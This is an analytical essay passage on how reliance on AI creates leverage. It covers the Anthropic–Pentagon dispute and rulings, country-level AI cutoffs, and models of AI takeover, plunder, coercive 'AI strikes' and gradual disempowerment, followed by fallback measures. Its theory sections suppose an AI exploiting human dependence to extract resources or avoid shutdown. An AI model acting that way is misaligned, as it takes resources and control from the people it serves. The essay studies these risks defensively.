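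On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other federal agency. This was the kind of joint threat Clayton and colleagues describe, because refusing in one relationship would end many others. Hegseth also warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

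Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to help the department move to another supplier and to keep Claude available on Anthropic's terms until the move was complete. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential. But a buyer can fear a supplier because it is essential, as some Europeans feared Gazprom. The stronger objection is that Hegseth had told Anthropic the department had many other suppliers, which suggests that it did not depend heavily on Claude.

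President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and in March the Department of War told its staff to remove them within 180 days. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The six-month period suggests roughly how long the department thought it might need to replace Claude.

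Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but did not give way. The government later defended a narrower penalty than the one it had announced. The Justice Department told the California court that one of the designations would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

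Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August the California district court set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

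The rulings also differed on Anthropic's ability to withhold Claude. The department used a special version, Claude Gov. The California court found that Anthropic had no backdoor into it, could not see directly how the department used it, and had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. The majority in Washington answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" such a change in Claude's design.

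These two accounts of Anthropic's control are compatible. A supplier that cannot switch off the version its customer already has may still gain leverage from the next version, which the customer will need sooner if AI is improving quickly. A government that owned a permanent copy of Claude could hold out for months, but after a few years it would be using a much weaker model than its rivals.

There is little sign that Anthropic meant to use this leverage, but as with chokepoints, a supplier can frighten a customer away without making a threat. The department's suspicion came partly from an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority still worried that AI models could shut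 down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the government gained leverage over other AI companies by making an example of Anthropic, even though Anthropic refused to concede. Having other suppliers made this easier for the government. But it still wanted Anthropic's products, and in August it was discussing using a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

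Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Cutting off countries

AI companies also refuse to serve some countries and the firms linked to them. Amodei says in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, and Chinese AI companies responded by offering OpenAI's customers free help to switch. Both companies wanted to keep their models away from certain users, and neither made a demand that customers could have met to regain access.

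Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit was closer to a dispute over terms. The unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, which Microsoft said broke its rules against mass surveillance. The Guardian, whose reporting led to the decision, said the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Like the Pentagon, the unit could turn to another supplier and keep its policy.

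Governments have more power than companies to close off such alternatives, because one government may have authority over several suppliers. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that governments could force AI companies based in their countries to serve as tools of foreign policy. It reports that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models, compared with Europe's three. A country that switched from one American company to another would still depend on the United States. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies run some of its main facilities.

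Most of the precedents Just Security cites involve hardware, such as chips and rare earths. Another is Elon Musk's ability to affect the fighting in Ukraine by controlling Starlink's satellite coverage. Cutting off a country's access to AI models to win a political concession seems largely untried. As with other chokepoints, it would probably work best the first time.

Countries that host foreign data centres have some leverage in return. A data centre's owner, like the mine investor in Hirschman's example, cannot easily move the building or its power supply. But the owner can copy the models to another country within hours, and the chips lose value every year, so the host government would gain less than from a mine.

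### Whether a powerful AI would choose to trade

If AI systems become able to act for themselves, they might prefer lawful trade to coercion. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that an AI could sell its labour and buy what it wants, even if its goals differ from ours. A violent takeover might fail, and even planning one would be risky. Each AI system will also eventually become obsolete, and if it had helped to rob people because they were weak, it would have set a precedent for newer systems to rob it.

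This argument is more convincing about theft than about leverage. In a lawful economy, a supplier can still raise its price or refuse to sell. An AI that owned its labour could obey every law and still demand a great deal from a hospital that could not work without it. Barnett's scenario therefore protects people from such demands only if AI systems compete with one another, or if people keep some other way to get the work done.

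Salib and Goldstein start from a less friendly situation, in which people and an AI each choose between attacking and leaving the other alone. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so they fight, although both would prefer peace.

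Their proposal for AI rights, which include the right to sue for damages, would add the gains from many small trades to the value of peace. If this trade is worth another 5,000 to each side, peace brings each of them 8,000, more than a surprise attack would. Each side should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that the other will too. If the trade is worth only 2,500, the required chance rises to two in three. So peace becomes harder to maintain as the AI's gains from trade shrink, and they may shrink quickly once it can do people's work itself.

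### Why a superintelligence might take only part of what people have

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish. Thompson argues that even this AI might restrain itself, because people who lose everything will produce less or move to a rival AI's territory.

Suppose an AI could take everything people make this year, worth 100, but could then take only 20 in each later year. If it took 60 a year instead, people would stay and keep producing. The AI does better by taking 60 a year if it values a gain next year more than half as much as the same gain today.

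Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but a model that expects its developer to replace it soon has little reason to wait. Neither does an AI that can grow very quickly. If it can double its resources every year, 100 units taken today become 200 next year. Such an AI would be indifferent between taking 60 units a year and taking everything at once, and one that could grow faster would take everything at once.

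Avoiding plunder is also a low standard. In this example, people still lose 60 per cent of what they make every year. Thompson compares the AI to a ruler who taxes people heavily but leaves them enough to keep working, and accepts that people would be much better off if they could punish the AI.

If an AI had only one chance to take from people, they could also resist by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that have not been made, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose it would gain 40 by buying their goods and 10 by ignoring them. It will pay in advance as long as waiting for the goods does not reduce the 40 to less than 10. This is the human counterpart of an AI strike, and it works only while the AI wants something that people make.

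Thompson's worst case requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and that the AI cares little about the future. Reliance on AI could help bring about the first condition. In the model, people punish an AI only if doing so would hurt them less than the AI already has. Suppose an AI takes something worth 10, and people could respond by cutting off its power. If they hardly use the AI, they might lose 5 by doing this, so the AI has reason to behave. Once they rely on it, they might lose 30. They will then accept the loss of 10, unless they expect enough further losses that stopping the AI is worth losing 30.

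This extension of Thompson's model may describe the most plausible way for an AI to benefit from human reliance. The AI does not have to organise a strike or even make a demand.

### Why people and AI might fail to agree

Goldstein accepts that war would destroy resources both sides could have shared, but thinks that people and AI are unusually likely to misjudge each other. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of those resources. If each side gives itself an even chance of winning, each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so many peaceful deals would be better for both. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent, and no deal can give both that much.

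Such overconfidence is plausible because there has never been a war between people and AI, and benchmark scores are of little use for predicting who would win one. Goldstein also expects that many people will keep thinking of AI as a tool and so see no need to bargain with it. The same mistakes could occur without a war. An AI might overestimate how badly people need it, and a government might assume that its staff could manage without AI because they did five years ago.

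Goldstein also worries that people and AI would lack shared stopping points in a conflict. Countries at war have often limited the fighting by respecting a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has its own cities and civilians to protect, which AI systems may not have. A dispute over work might lack similar limits. Striking nurses usually keep emergency wards running, but no such custom exists for AI systems, or for companies that cut off a country's access to them.

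Goldstein discusses AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, so these arguments apply only weakly to today's models. The arguments apply better to governments, which have already misjudged each other's dependence on gas and rare earths.

### Losing influence without any threat

People might lose influence even if nobody withheld AI from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, spend and pay taxes. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI takes over most work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

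Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers, and a general strike would halt most of that. If AI companies later provide 90% of revenue, the same strike threatens only 10%. Even if the workers' options if talks fail haven't changed, they have lost leverage because the government depends on them much less.

Competition could drive this process without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a competitor that lets AI make them faster. The competitor's owners can then use their profits to lobby against rules that would protect human work. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain fairly rich while losing their say over what the economy produces, or could become too poor to meet their basic needs. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent either outcome, since the owners might be the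 ones replacing people.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in a 2025 series of essays on what they call the intelligence curse. They compare AI to oil in countries whose rulers can live off oil revenue and so have little need to educate or listen to their citizens. Norway avoided this outcome, but it had a stable democracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine want to make AI safer, spread it widely so that people remain economically useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before too much power has shifted.

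Both arguments may underrate how long political rights can outlast economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. But pensioners also have the sympathy of workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the government still needs those workers. A whole population that no company or government needed would be in a weaker position.

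This kind of decline requires different safeguards than a threat to cut off AI does. A hospital with an excellent backup system could survive an AI strike or an embargo, but the backup would not make a government care about the hospital's patients. To make it care, people would need votes, property or work that others still value.

### Ways to keep a fallback

A second supplier is the simplest protection against a single company's leverage. The Pentagon could carry out its threat against Anthropic partly because it already had access to other companies' models. A customer with two suppliers has to pay to test both systems and train staff on them, and may get a smaller discount because it splits its business. The benefit disappears if both suppliers answer to the same government, run on the same cloud service or fail for the same reason.

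Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to have plans for leaving suppliers of important computing services. Similar rules could cover the AI that hospitals and power companies use. But an untested plan may fail, especially if every customer needs the same alternative on the same day.

A downloaded model keeps working if its supplier cuts off access, but it slowly goes out of date. A small hospital may not be able to afford the chips and staff to run one alone. Open models also put others at risk, because nobody can recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous or stop its users from removing its safeguards. They also don't help much if many AI systems jointly refuse to work, since the downloaded model might refuse too.

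Few countries can build everything themselves, so Just Security recommends agreements between trusted partners. It points to the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail. The AI equivalent might be a promise to share computing capacity in a crisis. Chips lose value too quickly to leave idle, so governments could pay companies for the right to suspend less urgent work, such as training new models, and use the chips for hospitals and power grids. France and the United Arab Emirates have agreed on a large data centre in France to serve the UAE, though this would leave the UAE dependent on France.

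If all AI became unavailable or unsafe to use, people would need to do essential work without it, which requires practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

Lost output can easily discourage a company from having its staff practise working without AI. Suppose they practise one day in twenty and get half as much done on those days. The company loses 2.5 per cent of its yearly output. If AI then fails for a month, the practised staff lose 50 per cent of that month's output instead of 80 per cent, which saves 2.5 per cent of a year's output. Practice therefore breaks even if such a failure happens every year, but loses more output than it saves if the failure happens once a decade.

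This calculation leaves out the stronger bargaining position that the company has with its AI supplier, even in years when nothing fails. It also leaves out the benefit to other people. A government can more easily shut down a dangerous AI system if hospitals can keep working without it, but a hospital earns nothing from making this possible. Governments may therefore have to pay for practice or require it, starting with services that people cannot go without for even a few days.

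Some of these measures could work much faster than others. A company that already has suitable chips could have a downloaded model running within days, though testing it would take longer. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, with other suppliers available. Nurses, engineers and grid operators take years to train, and they learn much of their work from experienced colleagues. A country that wants people to be able to work without AI has to start training them while those colleagues are still there to teach.
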